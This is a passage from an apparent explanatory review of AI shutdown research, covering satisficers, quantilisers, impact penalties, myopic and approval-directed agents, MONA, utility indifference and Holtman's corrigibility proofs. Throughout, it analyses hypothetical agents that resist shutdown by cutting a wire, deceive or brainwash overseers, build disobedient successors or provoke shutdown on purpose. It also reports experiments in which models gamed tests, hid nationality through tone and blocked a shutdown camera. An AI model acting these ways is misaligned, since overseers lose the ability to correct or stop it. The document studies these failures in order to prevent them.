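Armstrong's main objection is that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser can expect at least as much utility as a satisficer in the same position, and an agent that can rewrite itself may find this easier than working out a complicated plan. A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to reach its target. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9, or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before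 the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which isn't enough. If she becomes a maximiser before the toss, she will choose the 10 if she wins, so she can expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

If Sally could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, she would end up acting like a maximiser without rewriting herself. An agent that can't rewrite itself might build a maximiser to do the work for it. That maximiser might keep working after its maker was satisfied, and if it wanted as many facts as possible, it would have the original reason to resist shutdown.

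I think this shows that becoming or building a maximiser is often an acceptable option for a satisficer, but not that a satisficer would usually choose it. Sally had no other way to reach her target, whereas an agent that is already 99% sure of success can reach a 95% target by doing nothing. The danger is greater when the target is hard to reach, because most plans that reach it may then be extreme. Designers could set easy targets, but they would have to know in advance which ones were easy.

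### Choosing at random from the better plans

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantiliser. It starts with actions its designers trust, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks these by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction, q. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the quantiliser as a compromise between a human and an expected-utility maximiser.

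Suppose there are 1,000 plans that a person would be equally likely to follow, and q is 0.01. The quantiliser picks at random from the ten best, so each of those becomes 100 times as likely, rising from a probability of 1/1,000 to 1/10, and the rest drop to zero. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that, in general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted range.

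So if a person doing the agent's job would cut the wire one time in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would cut it at most one time in 10,000. A maximiser would cut it every time if that was the best plan. The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 100 times what it would be under the trusted range, even if the utility function ignores the harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will probably be fine, but someone who searches for the best apple by a faulty standard might pick the rotten one.

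If people would hardly ever build a maximiser to do their work, a quantiliser would rarely do so either, even if it expected the maximiser to get the best results.

However, the bound applies to each choice separately. Suppose disabling the button takes three steps, and a person would take each one only 1% of the time. A person would take all three one time in a million, but a quantiliser that chose each step separately with q = 0.01 could take all three with certainty. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Choosing a whole year's plan at once would restore the bound, but designers would then need a trusted range of year-long plans. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted ranges would come from, which is especially unclear for work that no person has done.

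Quantilisers also give up some performance, because the bound applies to brilliant actions as well as terrible ones. If only one person in a million would think of a certain experiment, the quantiliser will run it at most one time in 10,000. A smaller q makes the experiment more likely but also allows more harm. Suppose ordinary human plans do an average of 0.2 facts' worth of harm that the utility function leaves out:

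| Fraction q | Average facts found | Most harm on average | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 80 | 200 | −120 |

The numbers of facts are invented, but the harm follows Carey's formula. The guarantee also requires a limit on how much good the utility function leaves out. If the function could leave out unlimited good and unlimited harm, only imitating the trusted range would have any guarantee.

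Carey tested quantilisers on three simple games with flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise points leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers beat the maximisers at the intended task in all three games. With q = 0.01, they also did much better than plain imitation at hopping. But they did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including the only one where the theory's guarantee applied.

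*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says this kind of limit is unlikely to be worth its drawbacks, because it restricts all of an agent's plans, harmful or not. In a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, one of the people who wrote *Risk-Averse AIs* said that how to train a quantiliser at all is an open problem.

### Penalties for side effects

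Designers could instead let the agent maximise but subtract something for the changes it makes to the rest of the world. Its reward is then

task reward − λ × (distance from a baseline),

where the baseline is usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, the agent will walk around a vase to save it but still break eggs to make an omelette.

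*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures the distance by relative reachability, which is how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states of the world, averaged over all of them. Breaking a hundred vases rules out more states than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

Penalising only losses of reachability can give the wrong result for shutdown. An agent that stays on can reach more states than one that is off, so disabling the off switch doesn't count as damage. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent that could reach its goal only by disabling a switch that would otherwise end the run. They compared its situation with what would have happened had it never acted. The agent disabled the switch when they penalised only losses of reachability, but left it alone when they penalised gains as well.

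*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for any change, up or down, in how well it could pursue a set of other goals. These goals can be random, and five were enough in one of its tests. An agent that is off can't pursue any of them, so avoiding shutdown changes its abilities a lot. Instrumental convergence, which normally favours resisting shutdown because staying on is useful for so many goals, therefore makes the penalty for resisting large.

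Suppose the fact-discovering agent could earn a total of 20 points on the other goals if it kept running and none if it were off. Cutting the wire reduces its chance of shutdown by 0.25, which changes the expected total by 0.25 × 20 = 5 points and adds 5λ to c. Cutting the wire was worth 15 facts, so any λ above 3 is enough to stop the agent from cutting it. If the agent expected to find far more facts by staying on, λ would have to be higher.

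The penalty's effect depends on how it is calculated. One version of the agent compared disabling the switch now with waiting a single step. Waiting hardly changed its prospects, because it could still disable the switch on the next step. In a simple example with one other goal, this comparison gives a penalty of 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown gives 250 at the discount rate Turner and colleagues used. That version disabled the switch unless the penalty's weight, λ, was above 1, and at those weights it never reached a goal that ended its run. A version that looked several steps ahead passed the test.

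*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) surveys other ways these penalties fail. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for an agent driving a car on a motorway. A penalty on the amount of waste from a chemical plant could favour a small amount of poison over a larger amount of oxygen. The right weight for the penalty can also be hard to find, because lowering it in steps might take the agent straight from doing nothing to acting dangerously.

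An agent may also undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues describe one that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks, as it would have if the agent had never acted. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it also removes the incentive to close a door the agent opened on its way out. Another proposed remedy is to reward the agent for as long as the task stays done, but this gives it a new reason to prevent shutdown, since it continues to collect rewards after it has finished.

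Greater ability makes one of these problems worse. Almost any movement eventually changes the weather, and an agent that could predict such effects in detail might incur a large penalty for everything it did. Lindner and colleagues don't recommend making the agent worse at prediction, because it needs to predict side effects to avoid them. The penalty has to distinguish changes that matter from changes that don't, which requires designers to specify much of what people value.

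### Whether useful goals can have limits

Thorstad notes that people who expect alignment to be difficult often argue that it is hard to find useful goals for which power has no value. Many single tasks, such as translating a letter, have a natural end. But people usually want a system to keep working, and a limit on each task may not limit the total. An agent that wants to find 20 facts every day has nothing more to gain today once it has found them, but if there are 200 days left in the year, shutdown could still stop it from finding 4,000 more. Whether that matters to the agent depends on how far ahead it plans.

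The limit can be on how much the AI values its pay rather than on the task. Thornley and MacAskill point out that hedge fund traders are cautious with their own money, but their employers pay them in ways that encourage them to take more risks with the fund's. In the same way, an AI could work on an open-ended project for pay, valuing each additional payment less than the last. It would still prefer more money to less, so it needn't become lazy as it grew richer.

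A goal with a definite end removes the agent's reason to resist shutdown only when the work is done or nearly done, but overseers are more likely to need to shut the agent down while it is still working.

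## Goals that look only a short way ahead

An agent with unfinished work may still have no reason to resist shutdown if what it would lose lies too far in the future for it to care about. Researchers call an agent myopic if it gives no weight, or rapidly decreasing weight, to what happens after a short period.

Researchers use the word "myopic" for agents that work quite differently. An agent that discounts the future values a result less the later it arrives. An episodic agent gives full weight to everything that happens before some deadline and none to anything after it. An agent that acts on approval chooses each step by how somebody immediately judges that step, without adding up future results.

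### Valuing later gains less

With the usual figures, cutting the wire gains the fact-discovering agent 0.25 × 80 = 20 facts and loses it 5. Suppose it loses the 5 facts now but gains the 20 only t steps later, and that each step of delay multiplies a fact's value by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent then cuts the wire if

20γ^t > 5, which is the same as γ^t > 0.25.

With a discount factor of 0.9, this holds for up to 13 steps, and with a factor of 0.99, for up to 137. With a factor of 0.5, it holds for only one step, because a gain of 20 facts two steps away is worth exactly 5 facts now. The time these steps take depends on how often the agent acts, since each action begins a new step.

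This protection is weaker against a more capable agent. If the agent lost only half a fact by cutting the wire, doing so would be worthwhile for gains up to 35 steps away at a discount factor of 0.9, and up to 5 steps away at 0.5.

Discounting may also just postpone resistance. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the gain is 20 steps away. Cutting the wire now isn't worth it, but cutting it ten steps from now would be, because the gain will then be only ten steps away. If the agent expects to have the same opportunity later, it can leave the wire alone now and plan to cut it then.

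### What a patient agent will pay

Designers could make the agent even less patient, but this would also affect its useful work. Suppose building a microscope would lose it 5 facts now and gain it 20 later. The agent would build the microscope under exactly the same condition as it would cut the wire, so an agent too impatient to cut the wire would also be too impatient to invest in better equipment.

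Thornley makes this conflict precise in the last of his three theorems about shutdown. It concerns agents whose success at each step one can express as a number, and it needs these conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Pareto Indifference: the agent is indifferent between two histories if they bring the same success at every step and the button press comes at the same time in both.
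- Completeness and Transitivity, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.
- Patience: in the situation in question, the agent would give up some success at an earlier step for enough extra success at a later one, and would refuse a little extra now if it lost enough later.

Under these conditions, the agent will accept less success early on to prevent or cause a later button press. The proof compares two histories that are identical until a press cuts one short and the agent carries on in the other. By Completeness, the agent prefers carrying on, prefers the press, or is exactly indifferent.

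Suppose the agent prefers carrying on to having its shutdown button pressed. By Patience, it would like even more to lose a little success early and gain more later. By Transitivity, it also prefers that trade to the press, so it would accept the early loss to avoid being shut down. If it instead prefers the press to carrying on, it also prefers the press to a history with a little more success early and much less later, so it would give up the early success to be shut down. If it is indifferent between the press and carrying on, both results follow.

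Thornley illustrates this with the fact-discovering agent. To be of much use, it should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. Suppose it also doesn't care whether it shuts down straight after the first step or spends one more step finding nothing. Then it would give up 50 facts at the first step to delay shutdown until after the second, so that it could find 101.

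This doesn't take much patience. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 values 101 facts one step away as much as 50.5 facts now, so it would give up 50 facts now to get them. With a factor of 0.9, it would give up as many as 90. Thornley expects an agent without even minimal patience to look to us like it is "flailing wildly", because it would ignore everything after its next action.

The theorem is about which histories an agent prefers, so it doesn't show that the agent will ever get the chance to gain more time by making such a sacrifice. Thornley thinks it could be promising to train impatient agents by giving them smaller rewards for facts they find later. This approach depends mainly on whether people can ensure that interfering with the button requires a larger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make. That would be hard with a superintelligence, which might find a way to interfere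 while giving up almost nothing.

### Caring only until the episode ends

A deadline avoids part of this conflict, because the agent can be perfectly patient until the deadline and indifferent to anything after it. Suppose the fact-discovering agent counts only the facts it finds before midnight. It will spend the morning building a microscope that helps it find more facts in the afternoon, but it has no reason to prevent its overseers from shutting it down tomorrow.

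The agent may still resist being shut down partway through a day. With eight hours left, a shutdown would lose it 32 facts, so it would give up 5 to stop the overseers. With one hour left, a shutdown would lose it only 4, fewer than it would give up by resisting, so it would let them go ahead. The overseers can therefore safely interfere between one day and the next, but in an emergency they may need to act sooner.

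*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design built around such a deadline. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The agent chooses actions to maximise its reward for the current episode only. The episode ends when the operator presses a button to open the door, or when a time limit runs out.

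Nothing the agent does can affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the operator has given all the rewards for that episode. Power in the outside world would therefore come too late to increase those rewards. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would hold even if the agent knew everything, including how to take over. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), an extended version of the paper, presents the design as an exception to instrumental convergence.

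The agent could still be very capable. A human mentor chooses its actions in some episodes, and the agent hands over control more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. Cohen and colleagues prove that these episodes become rare and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better than the mentor. For example, if the operator gave it enough data about cancer, it might propose groundbreaking research even though the mentor knew little about it.

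Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their own safety argument. The agent has to learn how its rewards work, and it could form the wrong theory. It might suppose that its reward is whatever number is stored in a certain memory cell of the computer, rather than the number the operator typed. As long as nobody has tampered with the cell, both theories fit everything the agent has seen. But an agent that believed the memory-cell theory might trick the operator into starting something outside that would later lead to tampering with the cell.

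One proposed way to rule this out is to make the agent prefer theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that tracks the outside world as well as the room should need more memory than one that tracks only the room. If that assumption is right, then the stronger the preference, the closer to certain it is that the agent will eventually settle on harmless theories for good.

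That guarantee covers only the long run, and the agent might do harm before then. The memory assumption is plausible but unproven. Cohen and colleagues' evidence for it is that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments, which falls short of the claim they need. No real computer could run the algorithm, since it would have to simulate the entire world many times. They hope engineers could build the same features into practical systems.

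The rewards inside the room also matter for shutdown. If the operator opens the door early, the agent gets nothing for the remaining steps, so it has a reason to keep the operator inside until the time runs out. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it concerns only the agent's influence on the outside world. The agent can influence the operator only through text on a screen, but a superintelligence might be very persuasive.

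The agent also has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people could discover the fault and try again, perhaps by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last proposal. This seems too relaxed if the proposal is for a new drug and the fault shows up only after people have taken it. But the agent would have had no reason to aim for that harm, so it would still be a real improvement on one that wants its overseers out of the way.

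### Acting on approval

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an approval-directed agent, which uses neither a deadline nor future rewards. It estimates how highly its overseer, after long thought, would rate each available action, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If the fact-discovering agent worked like this, and its overseer would give 0.9 to searching an archive and 0 to cutting the wire, it would search the archive. The number of facts at stake would affect its choice only by affecting the ratings.

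People have disagreed about whether such an agent is goal-directed. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah uses a test much like Dennett's but emphasizes how an agent behaves in new circumstances. One program might play noughts and crosses by working out the best move, and another by looking moves up in a table. They play identically until somebody changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program then still plays perfectly, while the second loses to almost anyone.

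A reader objected that approval-directed agents seem to pass this test. The reader argued that doing what somebody else likes is a goal, and that leaving it out looks like an ad hoc exception to the definition. Shah replied that he now broadly agreed and would no longer call these agents "not goal-directed", but that it still matters whether an agent's goals are its own or come from someone else.

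An approval-directed agent seems to be goal-directed by any of the definitions so far. It maximises expected approval, we can predict it by asking what its overseer would approve of, and it may search through many actions to find the best one. But it doesn't have the usual reason to protect its power supply, because staying on has no value to it unless the overseer approves of what it does to stay on.

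An approval-seeking agent that wants to receive high ratings has a reason to deceive the overseer, or to brainwash them into approving of everything. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* discusses a remedy that Abram Demski described in 2018, in which the overseer as they are now evaluates each plan. They would give the plan "brainwash the overseer" a terrible rating, because they have not been brainwashed and hate the idea.

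The post's analogy is a man called Alex, who takes pride in his honesty because he admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he doesn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. As soon as he thinks of such a trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. People like Alex are decent evidence that an intelligent mind can work this way at least some of the time, though people who take pride in their honesty also lie.

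Nobody knows how to build an AI system that reliably does what its overseer would approve of. The system might have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, far too many for a person, so it would need a learned substitute for the overseer. The substitute might approve of things that the real overseer wouldn't, and a capable planner would be good at finding them. Even a faithful imitation of the overseer wouldn't know whether to approve an experiment that involves a concept no person has ever thought of.

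### Training on approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn approval into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that each action leads to a high total of present and future rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", adjusts it so that each action scores well on

immediate reward + approval,

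where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off in the distant future, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would.

The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high reward in a way nobody wanted. Suppose the fact-discovering agent gets a reward for each new fact. If it happens to cut its wire and then finds more facts than usual, ordinary training reinforces the cut. MONA reinforces it only if the overseer approved of the cut at the time.

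Three experiments compared the two methods using the same rewards. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. It earned rewards for correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed those tests but failed better ones. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that worked better.

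In the second, the same model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant each loan from the rewrite alone. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Another model checked for any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's, and nearly all its decisions matched the answers in the data. With MONA, it did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.

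The last experiment is the closest to shutdown. A simple agent on a grid earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the run when it detected a block going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to push one block in front of the camera so that it could score with both. In effect, it disabled the device that would have switched it off. With MONA, it pushed in one block and stopped. When the researchers let the agent optimise over more steps, it eventually blocked the camera again.

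These are small tests, and the camera experiment involved hardly any intelligence, but they do show the mechanism working as intended. In the programming task, the researchers confirmed that the MONA-trained model had tried the same tricks during training. It didn't keep them because they brought no immediate reward.

The result depends on the overseer judging an action before seeing how it turns out. In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval for each rewritten application on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made. The smuggling came back, because a summary that hinted at nationality now immediately earned a higher reward. They expect a prediction market to be risky for a similar reason, since traders might notice the hints, correctly predict a good result and give a high rating to something the overseer would have objected to.

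MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to get, and one misleading email might be enough to make an overseer approve. Designers would therefore have to keep each step too small for the agent to do anything terrible within it, and nobody knows how small that is for a superintelligence.

### Whether the horizon would stay short

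Developers may not want agents like this, because they could miss good strategies that their overseers don't recognize. In a Go match, AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to the world's best players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues admit that MONA would have had great difficulty producing it, since no overseer would have approved. They don't recommend the method for today's systems but propose it for later ones whose strategies people can't evaluate, which are also the systems whose surprising ideas would be most valuable.

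A reader of Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* thought that competition might push alternatives to goal-directed agents into resembling them. Shah answered that a system with a real chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, so an alternative doesn't have to match its performance in every other respect. This is true for the world as a whole, but a single company might still gain from the extra performance while everyone shared the risk.

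Seeking approval can also make a short-sighted agent act as if it cared about the distant future. *Non-myopia stories* lists implicitly far-sighted objectives among the ways myopic training could go wrong, and credits the point to Richard Ngo. Suppose the overseers rate each action only by how many facts they expect it to lead to by December. An agent that takes the highest-rated action would then behave much like one that wanted as many facts as possible by December. The wire is safe only because the overseers care about more than facts when they see the agent reaching for it. If they don't understand what a step is for, they may approve it because of the facts they expect it to produce.

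A short-sighted training signal may not produce a short-sighted agent. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee anything about what the agent learns. *Non-myopia stories* describes other possibilities, including a series of short-sighted agents that each make a sacrifice for the next, assuming that earlier ones did the same for them. Training would normally eliminate this behavior because the sacrifice lowers the reward, but it couldn't do so once training was over.

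In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Carlsmith discusses a more ordinary way for an agent to acquire long-term goals. Suppose an agent is trained on episodes that last a month. Its rewards can't depend on what happens to distant galaxies in the year five trillion, so training never directly pushes it to care about that. Training would penalise it for giving up rewards this month for the sake of those galaxies. Still, Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make an agent somewhat more likely to come to care about what happens after they end, because it gets used to thinking about long-term consequences.

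Short episodes aren't necessarily safer. A company that wants an agent to maximise its profits over a year can't wait a year after every attempt, so it might instead reward the agent each day for actions that seem likely to lead to profit. The agent could learn to care about the daily assessment or about next year's profits. The company hopes for the second result, which gives the agent a goal that extends far beyond the episode.

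This is a difficulty for MONA, which also rewards actions immediately for their expected long-term usefulness. An agent that wanted the long-term result could earn excellent ratings as long as it agreed with its overseers about how to get there. Carlsmith adds that assessments made in advance are imprecise. Overseers might be able to tell that an agent's work will probably make the company successful, but not whether it will do a lot of damage along the way, so they could instil a somewhat different long-term goal from the one they intended.

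Short-sighted parts can also work together toward a long-term goal. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* describes a planner that spends an hour producing a plan for some larger goal, and an executor that spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for its successor. Neither part needs to care about anything beyond its hour. Shah offers this as a possible alternative to one agent with a long-term goal, but concedes that one could also describe the parts as maximising their total reward over all time.

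Like the laboratory planner connected to equipment, the combination could still cut the wire if people reward plans based on how many facts they are expected to produce. The executor would not resist if overseers shut it down on Wednesday, but Thursday's executor might already have instructions to cut the wire.

### Long tasks and distant goals

AI systems complete longer tasks every few months, but this doesn't show that they are acquiring far-sighted goals. METR's estimates measure how long a task would take a person, not how far ahead a system's goals reach. A stonemason could spend a lifetime on a cathedral just for each week's wages, without caring whether anyone finished it, while someone with an hour to live may care a great deal about what happens to their grandchildren.

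Language models are a modest example of how a system can do long, coherent work while looking only a short way ahead. As Farquhar and colleagues note, they are trained to predict one small piece of text at a time, yet they produce coherent paragraphs. An agent that looked only for the next step its overseers would approve of could likewise spend a year working through an archive, and it would have no reason to object if they stopped it partway through. By contrast, an agent that only answered short questions could care about the next century and slant its answers to influence it.

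## Objectives written to make the agent accept shutdown

Designers could change only what an agent counts as success and still let it plan as far ahead as its work requires. Its utility function would reward discovering facts until somebody presses the shutdown button, and reward shutting down after that. The hard part is setting the size of the second reward.

### How much to reward shutting down

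Soares and colleagues study this choice in a model with three steps. The agent takes an action, such as searching an archive or cutting the wire. Its programmers then either press the button or don't, and the agent observes which. Finally, it takes a second action, which may be to shut down. They look for a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
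2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
3. It has no reason to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal objective.

The simplest attempt scores the agent by a normal utility function, U_N, if nobody presses the shutdown button and by a shutdown utility function, U_S, if somebody does. Suppose U_N is the number of facts discovered, and U_S gives s points for shutting down and fewer for anything else. The agent will shut down after a press, however small s is. But before the press, it compares s with the number of facts it expects to find if nobody presses the button.

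With the earlier figures, the agent expects 100 facts if it keeps running. Cutting the wire lowers the chance of a press from 0.3 to 0.05, but the agent then expects only 95 facts if it keeps running. Leaving the wire alone is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3s, and cutting it is worth 0.95 × 95 + 0.05s, so the agent cuts the wire if s is below 81. The first theorem of Soares and colleagues is that there is always a threshold like this, below which the agent will make a sacrifice to prevent the press.

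Their second theorem covers the opposite case, in which the agent tries to get the button pressed. Suppose the agent could raise the chance of a press to 0.8 by alarming its overseers, but would lose 5 facts by doing so if it kept running. Alarming them is worth 0.2 × 95 + 0.8s, so the agent will do it if s is above 102. Setting s too high may be the more dangerous mistake, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm on purpose to make people press it.

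With s between 81 and 102, the agent does neither. But if the agent lost only a tenth of a fact from each kind of interference, the safe range would shrink to about 99.6 to 100.04. A superintelligence might interfere while losing almost nothing, so s would have to match almost exactly what it expected from carrying on.

That expectation also changes as the agent works. If s is 100 and a lucky find raises the expected total to 200 facts, the agent has a reason to keep the button from being pressed. If a fire in the archive lowers the expected total to 50, it has a reason to get the button pressed. Thornley's theorems, which cover a wider range of agents, point to the same difficulty.

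### Utility indifference

One solution is to set the reward using the agent's own calculations. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone ready to use a detonator to destroy an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. Normally, an AI that planned to turn on people would first take control of the detonator. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would probably leave the detonator alone, because that plan is simpler. This wouldn't require people to know what the AI wanted.

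In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does. Here a is the agent's first action, E stands for an expected value, and f is a correcting term:

f(a) = E[U_N, given no press and a] − E[U_S, given a press and a]

If somebody presses the button, the agent receives what it would have expected to get without a press, minus what it expects to get for shutting down.

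Suppose shutting down earns 20 points. If the agent leaves the wire alone, it expects 100 facts if there is no press, so the correcting term is 100 − 20 = 80. A press is worth 20 + 80 = 100, the same as no press. If the agent cuts the wire, it expects 95 facts if there is no press. The correcting term is then 75, so a press is also worth 95. Cutting the wire is therefore worth 95, however much it lowers the chance of a press, while leaving it alone is worth 100.

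Soares and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The probability of a press drops out of the calculation, so the agent won't give up anything to change it. In the resistance inequality, U and P are always equal. The agent still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because by then its first action has fixed the correcting term and only U_S depends on what it does next.

An agent that is indifferent to being shut down has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. If the button's wire blocked the door of a cabinet that held one more fact for the agent to learn, the agent would cut the wire.

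### Successors that don't obey

Utility indifference fails the fourth condition. Suppose the fact-discovering agent writes a program to search a distant archive. Making the program obey the shutdown button would take time that the agent could use to find a tenth of a fact. The designers anticipated that the agent might skip this step, so U_S subtracts about a million points if the program keeps running after a press.

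| Program | Expected U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Correcting term | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 99.9 | 20 | 79.9 | 99.9 |
| Disobedient | 100 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 100 |

In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent writes software for heavy construction machinery. The correcting term cancels the whole penalty, so the agent writes a program that leaves the machines running when somebody presses the button, rather than accept the slightest inconvenience to make them stop.

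*Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, traces the fault to the minus sign in front of U_S. Anything that makes shutdown go worse increases the compensation by the same amount. An agent that can rewrite its own code therefore has no reason to keep the part that shuts it down. Armstrong had already warned that a self-improving AI might undermine its own indifference.

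The fourth and fifth conditions also conflict. An agent that behaves as if only facts mattered until somebody presses the button must prefer 100 facts to 99.9. To resolve the conflict, designers would have to decide how many facts obedience is worth. They couldn't tell the agent to preserve obedience above all else, because it might then use enormous resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

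### Managing the news

Utility indifference can also give the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected utility given no press is 10. The correcting term makes a press worth 10 as well. Building the arm therefore raises the agent's expected utility from 5 to 10, although the coin is no more likely to land heads.

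Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news". The agent acts as if arranging for the button to be pressed after bad luck could prevent the bad luck. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive whenever an experiment turned out badly for its goals, so that people would press the button. If people tended to press the button after what the agent considered good news, it would have a reason to change that tendency.

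Armstrong recommended applying the correction to an event such as a quantum measurement, whose probability stays the same whatever the agent does. But overseers need to press the button for reasons, many of which the agent can affect.

A later proposal, by Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah, has the agent calculate the score it would expect if something outside its control held the button up, and the score it would expect if something held it down, then add the two. If something is holding the button up, the coin is as likely to land tails with the arm as without it, so the arm is useless. Nothing offsets the million-point penalty for the disobedient program either, so the agent makes the program obey. Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent might misjudge the world because it ignores real connections between the button and everything else, such as the fact that a press is normally evidence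 that the overseers have noticed a problem.

### What Holtman proves

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) improves the correcting term and tests it on a simulated agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points for each one made after that. It always earns 1 point for each electric car. People will press the button after six steps, but the agent can give up a tenth of its production to lobby them to press it earlier or later.

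Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any power to do so. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after the button press to exactly 2 points, the agent stopped lobbying. At higher rewards, it lobbied for an earlier press. The first two theorems predict this pattern.

Holtman's correcting term compares the agent's prospects under the two reward functions from the moment the button is pressed, whereas the earlier version started one step before. This mostly removes the incentive to manage the news. In a version of the coin example, the agent with the earlier correction gambled even with a 30% chance of winning, while the agent with the new one ignored the arm and gambled only if its chance was at least 50%.

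In the model, the agent's reward function is also part of the world, so the agent could damage or rewrite it. This gives the agent a reason to protect the whole function, including the part about shutdown. Holtman adds a large penalty for losing the equipment the agent would need after the shutdown button is pressed.

Holtman then proves that this agent acts exactly like one with the normal reward function (plus that penalty) before the press, and exactly like one with the shutdown reward function afterwards. The proof needs three conditions:

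- The agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function intact.
- The rewards for an event don't depend on which reward function the agent contains.
- Nothing else in the world responds to which reward function it contains.

The first condition excludes hostile worlds. In one simulation, a magical cat offered the agent free petrol cars to delete its correcting term, and six were enough to persuade it. Adding a penalty for changing the reward function raised the number needed to about 5,000, but such penalties also make an agent easier to blackmail.

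Without the third condition, the agent has a reason to build a device that would sabotage electric car production if it ever detected the pure shutdown reward function. The device never goes off, because the real agent has a combined reward function. But the correcting term subtracts the reward that a hypothetical agent with the pure function would get, and the device makes that reward smaller. Holtman gives a more complicated correction that removes this incentive and needs only a version of the first condition.

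Holtman concludes that the design meets all five conditions of Soares and colleagues, but the proof of exact equivalence covers only the first and last. To keep the agent from tampering with the button, engineers would have to make sure that tampering always used up resources. The agent's rewards count finished cars, so it has no explicit reason to ensure that a helper that builds only petrol engines obeys the button. Holtman expects, plausibly but without proof, that a capable agent will prefer helpers it can stop, because it may later want them to do something else.

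The agent's indifference also makes it wasteful. Even when it knows that the button will be pressed on the next step, it may spend its last step improving a petrol production line that it will never use.

### Following shutdown instructions properly

An agent can be indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed and still leave its overseers badly informed. Suppose the fact-discovering agent learns that its next experiment will contaminate the laboratory's water. It would gain nothing by telling its overseers, so they wouldn't know to press the button.

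Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore set a stricter standard, which they call shutdown instructability. It has three parts:

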